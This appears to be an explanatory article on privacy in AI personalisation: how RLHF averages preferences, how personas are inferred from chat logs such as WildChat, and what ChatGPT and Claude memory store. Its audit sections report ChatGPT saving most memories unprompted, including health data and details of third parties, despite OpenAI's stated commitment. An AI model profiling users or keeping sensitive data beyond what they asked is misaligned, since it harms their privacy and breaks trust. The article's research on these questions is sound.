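# Privacy norms and AI alignment methods that profile users across conversations

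## What are alignment methods that profile their users?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given all the tokens before it. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a whole answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the user's prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users chat with a model of this kind. The provider is the company that runs an assistant and holds its users' conversations.

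Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. This pre-training gives the model broad information but no particular tendency to use it helpfully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the next stage post-training. A good part of it serves alignment, which means adjusting the model to produce what people intend or prefer, without side effects such as deception.

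The best-known alignment technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators, usually paid, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In an illustration from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer drafts a polite apology with a new deadline; the rejected one advises the student to plead busyness and let the professor cope. From many such pairs developers fit a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a score r. They assume that the chance of a person preferring answer a to answer b is

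P(a over b) = exp r(a) / (exp r(a) + exp r(b))

When answers a and b have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. As a's score rises further above b's, the probability that a is preferred approaches one. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

### What averaging loses

The formula has no term for the person who judged the answers. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives a simple case in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. The reward model gives each answer a single score, so the best fit scores the direct answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, for every user. Training then favours direct answers. A user who is also in the minority on formality and level of detail gets a model that suits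 them badly on all three counts, because it is tuned to an "average user" who may not exist.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that under this pooling the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count whenever there is hidden context. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects a judgement but isn't available to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. Borda count is an old voting rule that ranks each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives. The ranking therefore doesn't account for how much an answer matters to the people who prefer it.

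One example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains slightly, but students who needed to know about the grant to see how they could afford college lose a great deal. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit from an answer that leaves the grant out, and 20% gain 10 units from an answer that includes it. Including the grant does more good on average (2 units against 0.8), but four users out of five prefer the answer without it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats feedback learning as a form of implicit voting, in which averaging can erase rare but important preferences.

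An obvious remedy is to give the model the hidden context by telling it who is asking, which in the admissions case means telling it the family's income. This creates a privacy problem, because the fact that would most improve the answer is one the student may prefer to keep private. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score, which reveals disagreement among annotators without identifying any of them. Gârbacea recommends that a system ask when it is unsure what a user prefers.

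### Personalised alignment

Personalised alignment means training or steering a model towards the preferences of an individual user and not only those of users on average. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposed limits for it in March 2023, when few such systems existed. A fuller paper, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024), objected to what it called the "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which feedback from typically fewer than a hundred people, following guidelines from a handful of developers, set the behaviour of models with hundreds of millions of users.

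Their definition adds one term to the model's basic calculation. An ordinary model computes p(wₜ | w₍<t₎), the probability of the next word given the words so far. A personalised one computes p(wₜ | w₍<t₎, Uᵢ), where Uᵢ stands for user i. The privacy implications depend almost entirely on what Uᵢ contains. It could be a sentence that the user typed into a settings page, or a profile that a model inferred from everything the user ever wrote. Kirk and colleagues distinguished explicit signals, such as stated preferences, uploaded documents and ratings, from implicit ones, which are conversational cues and prompting habits that the system uses to make inferences about the user. They judged profiling and invasions of privacy more likely with implicit signals, and warned of sorting people into categories without their consent. This was a forecast based largely on earlier research into social media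 and recommender systems. OpenAI had only just given ChatGPT a memory, meaning facts about a user that an assistant stores from earlier conversations and supplies to later ones.

Two years on, personalisation is a standard feature of the large assistants, and there is some evidence of what it buys. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated model answers two years before. Each of them talked, without knowing which was which, to four versions of an open model:

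| Version | Share of trials in which users preferred its opening answer |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with a component learned from that person's own ratings | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings pooled | 28.5% |
| Generic | 22.0% |
| Given a written description of the user in its prompt | 17.7% |

After full conversations, the individually tuned version led the pooled one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, so most of the benefit came from consulting a wider range of people and little from knowing which of them was asking. The version with a written description did worst, though Kirk and colleagues attribute much of that penalty to its shorter answers. They tested fairly small models, so the results can't establish what a frontier model would do with months of someone's conversations. Still, the results weaken the argument that models should profile users because averaging their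 preferences fails. Participants gave techniques that ask for preferences a mean acceptability of 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for techniques that infer them.

### Extraction, inference and use

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) defines personalisation as a system adapting its behaviour to information it has, or can infer, about an individual user. This definition groups together acts that raise different privacy questions.

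Extraction picks out a fact that the user stated, such as "had a fever" when someone writes that they woke up with a fever. Attribute inference derives a fact about a person that their text does not state. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, describe the two as successive hops and built a tool that performs them in order on a person's ChatGPT history. In their illustration, a user wants help with a sick-leave note to her manager, offers to send a client handoff the same night and mentions a recurring fever. The tool first records each of these as an observation. It then derives, with 78% confidence, that she may feel under pressure to work while ill, although she never said so. Some privacy research uses "inference" for both hops, but the narrower sense is better because it separates what users stated from what a system derived.

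Use is what happens to either kind of fact afterwards. The fact may shape the tone of the next answer, enter the data that train a new model, or reach an advertiser. Use needs separate treatment because it can be questionable even when nobody has inferred anything. An experiment by Akbulut and colleagues is an example. They wanted to compare a model that adapts to earlier conversations with one that adapts to a questionnaire, so they asked participants about their lives, habits and personalities. A model turned one group's answers into readable summaries, which were then used to tailor five days of relationship advice. The participants had supplied every answer themselves, but the questionnaire was presented as an eligibility check for the study, and they could not have known from this that it would shape the advice. A person can therefore state a fact freely without having agreed to how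 it is used. An internal ethics board had approved the design, and the researchers debriefed everyone and offered to delete their data.

Profiling means combining information about a person to infer or predict something about them. When a model does this with a user's conversations, the result is often a persona, a short description of that user. Some researchers do this deliberately. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes PersonaMem-v2, a dataset for studying how models can infer personas from long histories in which users mostly imply their preferences. The paper also describes a method for condensing such histories into a compact, readable memory.

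### Response preferences and personal attributes

A persona can describe a user's response preferences, such as wanting answers that are short, formal or supported with statistics, or it can describe attributes of the person, such as her occupation, her income or an illness. Some attributes, such as health, sexuality and political opinion, are sensitive, meaning that their exposure can cause serious harm. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues drew a similar distinction between preference personalisation, which covers features such as length and tone, and knowledge personalisation, in which the model accumulates information about the user.

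Much useful adaptation requires only a user's response preferences. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) defined writing-style preferences for a user, such as concise, casual and suitable for beginners, and let a small model keep learning from the exchanges. The model's answers started out even in comparisons, then won over 85% after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. The task did not require the model to know who the user was. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues train a model on real users' conversations, a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. They likewise instruct the model that writes the persona to list only how the user prefers the assistant to respond.

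However, preferences and attributes are hard to separate. A system can record an attribute as a preference, as in "prefers recipes suitable for a diabetic", and it can infer attributes from preferences. Gârbacea, who argues for personalisation, concedes that a system could predict political views, health conditions or sexual orientation from tastes in style and content that look harmless. Her framework for what to personalise does not fully address this problem. She treats style, tone, length and level of expertise as clearly appropriate to personalise, calls for safeguards on value-laden and sensitive topics, and keeps factual accuracy and safety-critical information the same for all users. These categories cover how the model behaves, but not what the system may find out about someone in order to behave that way. For example, a model could use a guess that a user is depressed to choose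 a gentler tone. Gârbacea's separate request that providers collect only the data that personalisation needs addresses the problem more directly.

### Five conversations

Marta, an invented user, illustrates these distinctions. She uses the same assistant five times between early May and late July and never says that she is pregnant.

| When | What she asks for | What a system could extract | What it might guess from this alone |
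|---|---|---|---|
| Early May | Edits to a note requesting sick leave | She is asking for time off sick | Some health problem |
| Late May | Whether an anti-nausea medicine is safe with coffee | She is asking about that medicine, and about coffee | Nausea, from any of a dozen causes |
| June | A household budget with one income fewer from autumn | One income stops in autumn | A redundancy, a return to study, parental leave |
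| Mid-July | A comparison of flats with a second bedroom | She is looking at flats of that size | A lodger, a home office, a relative, a child |
| Late July | Shorter answers | She wants shorter answers | Very little |

A persona limited to response preferences would contain little, because only "prefers short answers" has firm support. A model might add, based on the flats, that she likes to see options side by side, but even that would be a guess.

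An unrestricted persona could read: "Probably pregnant, with a baby due in the winter. Has needed time off work through illness. Household loses an income from autumn. Looking for a larger flat. Prefers short answers." Marta could trace most of these entries to something she typed, though the wording is a little more definite than hers. For example, she never said that the new flat would be larger than the old one. No single one of the five conversations supports the first entry, which becomes plausible only when a system reads them together. It may also be false. The nausea could come from migraines, the lost income could come from a partner's return to university, and the second bedroom could be for her mother. The provider would then hold a false claim about her body that she has never seen.

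If the guess that she is pregnant is right, a model that took it into account might give her a better and safer answer when she asks in August for a week of menus or advice about a painkiller. The admissions chatbot would likewise serve a poor student better if it had her family's income. But the same line in the persona could also influence a reply about whether to apply for promotion, or be used by a pram seller to decide whom to approach.

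Marta wrote each message to get one task done. She might have asked a pharmacist about the medicine and a bank about the budget, and she would not have expected them to share what she told them. A theory of privacy such as Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity can help determine whether she disclosed this information on terms that allow an assistant to combine it. Under contextual integrity, the answer depends on the legitimate norms of the social context to which each flow of information belongs.

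## How is a persona learned from a user's conversation history?

Researchers have published procedures for writing personas from real conversation logs and training a model on them. One of the most complete is Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, which Jin and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University developed in September 2025. They applied it to WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people held with OpenAI's models through a free website.

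### From logs to a list of preferences

The procedure first groups conversations by user. Jin and colleagues dropped users with fewer than three conversations, who had revealed too little for a persona, and users with more than 100, many of whom were probably automated programs. They also dropped non-English prompts and conversations of more than ten turns, and used a language model to select the users who gave meaningful feedback. Marta's five conversations would have met the three-conversation minimum.

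A language model then receives one user's messages and a short instruction to list up to five key points about how that user prefers the assistant to respond, and to output nothing else. This list is the persona. In one example, it records that the user likes answers with numbers, statistics and concrete evidence.

The instruction restricts what the model writes, but the model still receives the full conversation history. To learn that Marta likes short answers, it would process her sick-leave note, her question about the medicine and her household budget. The pipeline filters feedback and training examples for quality but doesn't check finished personas for personal attributes, so if the model wrote "prefers menus suitable for pregnancy", that line would be used in training.

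Many of the preferences were widely shared. In a random sample of 5,000 users, 84.5% preferred a serious and professional tone and only 4.9% a casual one, while 77.1% wanted a clear structure. Users were more evenly divided over length, with 49.9% preferring expansive answers and 36.0% concise ones.

### Training on the persona

For each request in the logs, a small version of Meta's Llama model generates 64 candidate answers with the user's persona in its prompt. An existing reward model, which also receives the persona, scores all 64. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one, y⁺, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, y⁻. No person compares the answers at this stage, so the persona is used in place of the user's own judgement. Jin and colleagues call this version user-based rewards.

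The model then trains on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, a technique that adjusts a language model directly on better and worse answers. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = −E[ log σ( β ( log [πθ(y⁺ | x, p) / πref(y⁺ | x, p)] − log [πθ(y⁻ | x, p) / πref(y⁻ | x, p)] ) ) ]

Here x is the conversation so far, including the latest request, and p is the persona. πθ(y | x, p) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y, and πref is the same probability under a frozen copy from before training. Each ratio therefore measures how much more likely training has made an answer. The constant β sets how much a given change counts, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and E averages over all users and requests. (Jin and colleagues print the formula without the leading minus sign, which a loss needs if training is to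 lower it.)

At the start both ratios equal 1, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The σ term is the familiar formula for the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b, with β times the logarithm of the ratio in place of the score r. It also includes p, which lets the same two answers rank differently for different users.

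A second version, user-guided rewrites, draws on what users said when an answer disappointed them. A classifier labeled 26.5% of all user messages as repeating an earlier request with some correction or addition, such as "make them creative". The model uses this follow-up to revise its earlier answer. The revision becomes y⁺, the original becomes y⁻, and training uses the same loss with the persona included. Some feedback makes answers worse, so Jin and colleagues discarded any revision that the reward model scored below the original, and filtered the remaining pairs for quality. Without this filtering, the gain on their user-based test was 2.5 points instead of 23.4.

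User-based rewards exist because most messages contain no such correction. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on the same logs, reports that about 82% of 10,000 sampled follow-ups contained no explicit feedback and 17% expressed dissatisfaction. A persona lets a developer get a training signal even from requests the user never reacted to.

### What the persona adds

Jin and colleagues tested the models on 100 WildChat users, holding back each user's last five conversations. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, compared each new answer with the one ChatGPT had originally given. The most informative comparison is with a control model trained on the same requests in the same way, except that its reward model received no personas.

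| Measure | Trained without personas | Trained with personas |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation: fits the user's persona better than ChatGPT's answer | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| Follows the user's request better | 43.3% | 46.8% |
| Overall user rating, as simulated by o3 | 47.9% | 51.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test with no particular user | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| Arena-Hard, a harder general test | 64.4 | 64.3 |

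The persona therefore adds 8.3 points to personalisation and 3.4 points to the overall rating, but almost nothing to the general test scores. Before this training, the Llama model had an overall rating of 32.5%. Training without personas raised that rating by 15.4 points, about four-fifths of the 18.8 points it eventually gained.

In these figures, neither model had a persona in its prompt when it answered. Adding one raised the persona-trained model's personalisation score only from 61.0% to 62.3%, and lowered its score for following requests from 46.8% to 44.7%. Much of what the model learned from personas must therefore have been useful across users, rather than specific to each one, which makes sense if more than four in five of them want a serious tone. Adding a persona to the prompt had a larger effect for user-guided rewrites, raising personalisation from 54.6% to 62.5%.

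The personalisation score also favours the method, because o3 wrote a persona using the same instruction as the training, then judged which answer fitted it. The score therefore measures agreement with an inferred persona, which no WildChat user confirmed was right. Ten human raters did prefer the trained models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons, but that result doesn't separate the effect of the persona from that of the other training.

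Jin and colleagues also compared training on data from 1,268 users, who each contributed a few interactions, with training on an equal amount of data from 10 users, who each contributed many. Training on the 1,268 users' data worked better, and the advantage grew with more data. They ran this comparison only for user-guided rewrites. The result suggests that a provider who wants a better model for everyone should learn a little from many people and doesn't need deep profiles of a few. The comparison didn't measure how well a deep profile would serve the person it describes, because they tested performance on a sample of users rather than on the 10 heavy contributors. Still, the PRISM-X experiment suggested the same conclusion.

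### What WildChat's users agreed to

Providers rarely release their users' conversations, so researchers had to find another source. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, describe how they offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, from April 2023 to May 2024. Visitors needed no account and paid with their data. They first had to accept an agreement under which the operators could:

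- collect their inputs, the model's outputs and technical details of their device and connection;
- use these for research, service improvement and product development;
- publish them or share them with third parties;
- keep them for as long as necessary.

A pop-up then asked visitors to confirm that their data "may be published or shared". These broad terms plainly cover a research group at Meta training a model on the text. But the terms that Zhao and colleagues list don't mention linking one person's conversations or inferring anything about the writer, which leaves open whether consent to publication extends to those uses. Users of a commercial assistant with a memory accept different terms.

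Users had no accounts, so the dataset doesn't directly record who wrote each conversation. The published version lists the browser version, accepted languages and a hashed IP address for each conversation. The hash is a code that hides the address of the internet connection but is the same each time that address appears. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could use these details to link conversations from the same user, though they don't provide such links. They also state that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation to an individual. Both statements can be true only if the text of the conversations doesn't identify the users.

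A "user" in this data is therefore often a guess. People who share a connection may appear as one user, and a person who moves between home and work may appear as two. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied a later release of WildChat and removed 3,099 hashed addresses that probably belonged to shared networks and accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. They still considered the remaining addresses far less reliable than the logins and cookies that identify Microsoft Copilot users. If Marta shared a connection with her partner, her persona could include his preferences, and a broader persona could include his illnesses.

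Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat over-represents experienced, heavy users compared with Copilot. The shared taste for serious, expert answers may partly reflect who used the site.

### What people disclosed there

Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, examined what these logs reveal. Their main sample was 5,000 English conversations, one per hashed address. Zhao and colleagues had already used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, yet a commercial detector still found identifying information in over 70% of queries. It appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code, where people presumably did not think they were disclosing anything. One conversation contained a real passport number.

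The 70% figure overstates the danger in one respect, because the detector also flagged company names, characters in stories and pieces of code that resembled web addresses. But it also understates the danger, because almost 15% of queries touched on a sensitive topic that such a detector isn't designed to find, such as sexual preferences or drug use. A request for the right amount of cannabis in a glass of milk reveals a good deal about the person asking, even though it contains no name or number.

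Such disclosures accumulate when conversations are linked. GPT-4 labelled 4.1% of the sampled conversations as concerning healthcare. If every conversation had that chance independently, a person with 20 of them would have a 57% chance of having raised a health matter at least once. This is only a rough guide because real topics cluster by person, but it shows how a low chance of disclosure in each conversation can become a much higher chance across a whole history.

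Users also disclosed facts about other people. One professor pasted in a student's details, including a mark, to get a letter of recommendation. Mireshghallah's lecture slides, *Membership Inference Attacks and Contextual Integrity for Language*, show a journalist pasting in a WhatsApp exchange with the mother of a disabled child and asking for an article. In those messages, the mother had stipulated that there be no photographs of her children and that only one of their conditions appear in print. She had never visited the site or seen its agreement.

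WildChat may contain more sensitive material than ordinary assistants receive, because some people probably chose it to avoid linking a request to their own account. Mireshghallah and colleagues alerted the maintainers before publishing, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that the maintainers took steps to remove more information. Even without identifiers, a model could still infer a persona from the tastes, worries and habits that remain in the text.

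### Personas that describe more of the person

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) uses a broader instruction than Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. It aims to imitate how a particular user writes. Its persona has fields for values, verbal quirks, expression style, usual length and background, and the model must write it in the first person, as if the user were making notes about their own habits. Values and background are attributes of the person, so this persona could include much of what a preference list would leave out.

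Wu (2026), in *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement*, proposes a system called IRIS that keeps revising its persona. It works in a loop:

1. A language model extracts observations from recent exchanges, including preferences, habits of phrasing and signs of trouble such as a reworded request or an abandoned session.
2. It writes a paragraph about the user from these observations.
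3. It uses the paragraph to predict what the user will say or prefer next.
4. It compares the prediction with what the user does, and if the error is large enough, revises the parts of the paragraph responsible.

A stability check limits how far the persona description's meaning can shift in one revision, so that one odd message doesn't change it too much. Wu's sample persona includes the detail that a user often works on Python data pipelines, which goes beyond how they want answers and suggests what they do for a living.

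IRIS also attaches the user's two most recent messages to the persona, word for word. Wu added them after a trial on passages from six published autobiographies, which tested whether the system could tell which of two statements an author had written. Supplying recent passages instead of the persona scored 25 points higher. Attaching the two messages to the persona reduced the gap to about 14 points. This addition is hard to reconcile with Wu's privacy advice, which is to keep only the persona, not the raw logs, after a session ends. By late July, Marta's persona would have included the full text of her message about two-bedroom flats.

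The benefit so far is small. Wu's main test used a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and others judge who was at fault. IRIS built personas of 100 commenters from their unrelated posts, then predicted the verdict each had given. It was right for 61 commenters, compared with 58 when no persona was used and 56 when only recent messages were used. The three-commenter gap between using a persona and using none could easily be chance. Wu has not yet tested the system on conversations with an assistant. Personas also may not need constant revision. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Copilot users over six months and found that individuals' habits changed very little, although they measured tasks and complexity of language, not preferences about answers.

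*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, September 2026) describes 826 profiles built from public posts on Bluesky, a social network, rather than from conversations with an assistant. Each profile draws on up to 100 posts. A language model looks for clues about the author in each post and is allowed to make "reasonable assumptions". For example, it infers "Photography Lover" from a post about taking 5,252 photos in one night. A second step merges duplicates, removes contradictions and writes a short biography. The same model then predicts how the person in each biography would answer or choose, and those predictions become training data. The people profiled on Bluesky are therefore not the users who benefit from the finished model.

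Very few people can fit the example profile that Li and colleagues give, although they describe the results as generalised archetypes and not identifiable people. The profile describes a business owner in Sydney who works in conveyancing and property valuation, runs an Indian catering venture, celebrates Diwali, believes in karma and sometimes supports a local MP. These details include religion and politics. In a separate test, a model given a profile and an unseen post correctly judged whether the profiled person had written the post 82.8% of the time. This suggests that the profiles are accurate, but also that they could help identify the people they describe.

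The profiles also contain errors. When Li and colleagues split 50 of them into 1,288 separate claims, a second model found support in the original posts for 88.2% of the claims. This leaves an average of about three unsupported claims per profile.

Models trained on these profiles mostly did better than models trained on simple invented ones, but only slightly better than models trained on a public set of invented personas that matches the statistics of a real population. On one film-recommendation test, scored from 0 to 1, a small Google model got 0.456 with the Bluesky profiles and 0.452 with the public set. If that holds more widely, developers could get most of the variety they want without profiling anyone. Real profiles also introduced a failure of their own, in which one model framed an answer about hazardous incidents around the user's interest in *Barbie*.

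Few studies have tested how people experience a model that acts on its own guesses about them. Akbulut and colleagues told their model to use the information supplied and not to speculate further about participants, so their experiment didn't test this.

### Learning from users without a persona

Two other methods from 2026 get some of the same benefits without building a profile. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* also uses WildChat, but treats each exchange separately and doesn't draw on the user's earlier conversations. After a user replies, the model recalculates the probability of each token in its previous answer, this time with the reply included in its input. Training discourages tokens that become less likely and encourages the others. For example, if a user asked for "yes" or "no" and complained about getting a full sentence, the extra words lose probability. With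 about 14,000 conversations and no personas, one small model rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, although three others gained under three points.

In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) use "persona" to mean the assistant's style rather than a description of the user. They train a small, fixed set of styles, such as warm or impersonal and concise or thorough, each as a separate add-on to the same model. A classifier then picks a style, or a combination, based on the current request or dialogue. All users share the same styles, and the system doesn't learn a profile of the individual.

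In tests by Shen and colleagues, another model judged that this method fitted users' preferences better than a single fixed style or a written style instruction. The researchers had rewritten each request to express a preference, which made the preferences easier to detect than they often are in real conversations. The method gives little help to someone who doesn't reveal a preference in the current conversation. Marta would have to ask for short answers again in August, unless the assistant let her save that one request as a setting.

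## What do deployed assistants store about their users?

ChatGPT and Claude can both remember a request like Marta's for short answers, even if she doesn't ask them to. They can also remember much more about her than how she likes her answers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which run them, store this information in different forms and set different limits on what it may include.

### How ChatGPT's memory works

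OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could tell ChatGPT to remember something or "let it pick up details itself". Either way, ChatGPT stored a short note called a saved memory, for example that the user owns a coffee shop. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model writes these notes during a conversation by calling an internal tool named "bio".

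In April 2025 OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on past conversations that had produced no saved memory. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, describes the method, in which a background process combines information from many of a user's conversations into a current account of that person. The earlier version only supplemented the list of saved memories, but the June version can replace it. The June version also revises the account as time passes, so a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one.

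The result resembles the personas that researchers build, but OpenAI doesn't limit it to response preferences. In one of its examples, ChatGPT plans the Singapore trip around the user's interest in wildlife photography, need for strong air conditioning and dislike of cramped seating when eating alone. OpenAI tested how well the new system recalls facts, follows preferences and stays up to date. These tests don't measure whether it leaves out information it shouldn't keep.

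When a user sends a new message, ChatGPT looks for remembered details that might improve the answer. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists the possible sources as past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. The details it selects correspond in practice to Uᵢ, which represents the user in Kirk and colleagues' definition of personalisation.

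Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about them, and can open a list of sources under some answers. OpenAI acknowledges that both are incomplete, and that the summary may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". The older memory list was easier to check because it showed separate entries. Marta could now find nothing about a pregnancy in her summary and still not know whether ChatGPT had inferred that she was pregnant.

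If Marta wanted ChatGPT to forget her question about the anti-nausea medicine, she would have to delete the chat, any saved memory made from it, and any file or connected email that contains the same information. Deleting the chat doesn't delete the saved memory, or vice versa. Selecting "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the matter less often, but doesn't delete its source. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. A temporary chat avoids most of this, because it neither creates nor updates memories.

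### How Claude's memory differs

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes memory as a set of separate topics that Claude writes as the user chats. Users can read, edit or delete each topic, but deleting a conversation doesn't delete the topics that came from it. Memory is on by default for personal accounts. Claude Cowork, a tool that carries out longer tasks, uses the same memory. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a user plans a conference in chat, and Cowork already has the city and the speakers when it prepares the budget.

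Claude differs from ChatGPT mainly in how it handles sensitive attributes. By default, Claude doesn't store topics such as health, ethnicity, religion, politics or gender identity. If users choose to include them, a notice appears each time Claude saves one. Switching the option off removes the saved details. Claude never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request.

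If this default works as Anthropic describes, it would keep Marta's nausea out of memory. But Claude could still save the lost income and the search for a two-bedroom flat, which also suggest a pregnancy. On paid plans, Claude can search old chats when the user asks about them, so it could still find the medicine question.

### An audit of 2,050 memories

Independent evidence about what assistants save comes mainly from ChatGPT. Dash and colleagues analysed ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people. The donors had obtained them under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The participants came from Prolific, a recruitment site for paid studies, and each had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe. Sixty-five participants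 had saved memories, 2,050 in total. In the conversations that produced these memories, about one in eleven user messages triggered one.

To find out who had initiated each entry, Dash and colleagues searched the triggering message for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed such a request, so they attribute the other 96% to ChatGPT. This may undercount users' requests somewhat, because their search phrases are English and 30 of the 65 people mostly wrote in other languages. Even so, the result differs greatly from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, which defines saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". OpenAI acknowledges on its main help page that ChatGPT also saves details by itself.

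Dash and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every entry using the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of entries and special-category data in 7%. The GDPR protects special categories, such as health, religion and sexual orientation, more strictly than other personal data. Of the 65 people, 54% had at least one entry with special-category data, and 35% had one about health.

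Both percentages are uncertain. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with the model only 74% of the time on average. That much disagreement matters a lot for a category as small as 7%, and the 74% doesn't show whether the model found too many cases or too few. The 28% also reflects a narrow reading of the law, because the GDPR counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, which would include nearly everything stored under someone's account. It is more useful as an estimate of the share of entries that contain identifying details, such as a name or an employer.

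The model also labeled 52% of entries as containing psychological content, and its labels for this category matched the human ones 93% of the time. One entry recorded that a user feared failure, particularly in big career decisions. Most of these entries were less intimate. About 73% of them fell under "desires", a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals and could cover a note that someone likes concise answers. Emotions appeared in about 7% of all entries and beliefs in about 5%.

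### How much ChatGPT inferred

Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared somewhere in the user's history. They report this average as if it were the share of memories "directly grounded" in what users said. The history included earlier memories, so a mistaken memory could count as support for a later one. The overlap was 47% when they compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, and 63% when they also included the user's earlier messages in the same conversation.

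Another test better shows how often ChatGPT went beyond the user's words. GPT-4o judged that 77% of memories stated or paraphrased something in the conversation history, 14% followed from it logically, and 9% had weak support or none. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. Some ratings were too low because GPT-4o didn't have access to files that users had uploaded.

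The audit describes an older product. Its participants had talked to GPT-4o, and it counted only notes written with the "bio" tool, so it couldn't capture what dreaming adds. Dash and colleagues also trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's notes, as part of building a tool that rewords messages to reveal less about the user. When they applied these models to messages that had not triggered a memory as well as those that had, the share of notes with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. A system that draws on whole conversations may therefore collect more sensitive information than the 2,050 entries suggest.

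### OpenAI's position on sensitive memories

In 2024 OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT "away from proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues found a similar commitment on OpenAI's help page in January 2026. That commitment is hard to reconcile with their audit, in which GPT-4o labelled 151 stored entries as special-category data, although users had requested only 84 entries of any kind. Even if all 84 were among those 151, users had not asked for the other 67.

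Labelling errors could explain part of that gap, but some cases are clear. One woman described her weight, several symptoms and a high blood-sugar reading, and asked whether she might have diabetes. ChatGPT saved her age, her weight category, the symptoms and the reading.

By late October 2026 the commitment no longer appeared on the help page. OpenAI now tells users that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT", and advises them to review their settings or use a temporary chat. The new wording is closer to what the audit found, but it leaves users to keep that information out of memory themselves. It also doesn't address facts that users never share but ChatGPT could infer, such as Marta's possible pregnancy.

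### A larger sample

Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, examined 12,112 memories from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. Only 0.6% of the entries showed any sign that the user had requested them, which supports the earlier finding that ChatGPT writes most memories unprompted. About 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how someone works. Others were more revealing:

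| Content | Entries | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 1,770 | 14.6% |
| Identifying details of people other than the user | 703 | 5.8% |
| Jobs, employers and other economic details | 700 | 5.8% |
| Locations | 509 | 4.2% |
| Family details | 452 | 3.7% |
| Highly sensitive material | 84 | 0.7% |

The 0.7% is not comparable with the 7% that Dash and colleagues found, because Garimella used "highly sensitive" for a narrower group of entries, such as passwords, medical records and signs of a mental-health crisis. One entry contained the username and password for a student's database, and others listed psychiatric medicines with their doses.

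ChatGPT had stored memories about other identifiable people for more than a quarter of the users, including children, former partners and colleagues. As in WildChat, these people had no say in the disclosure, but here ChatGPT had also selected the facts for later use.

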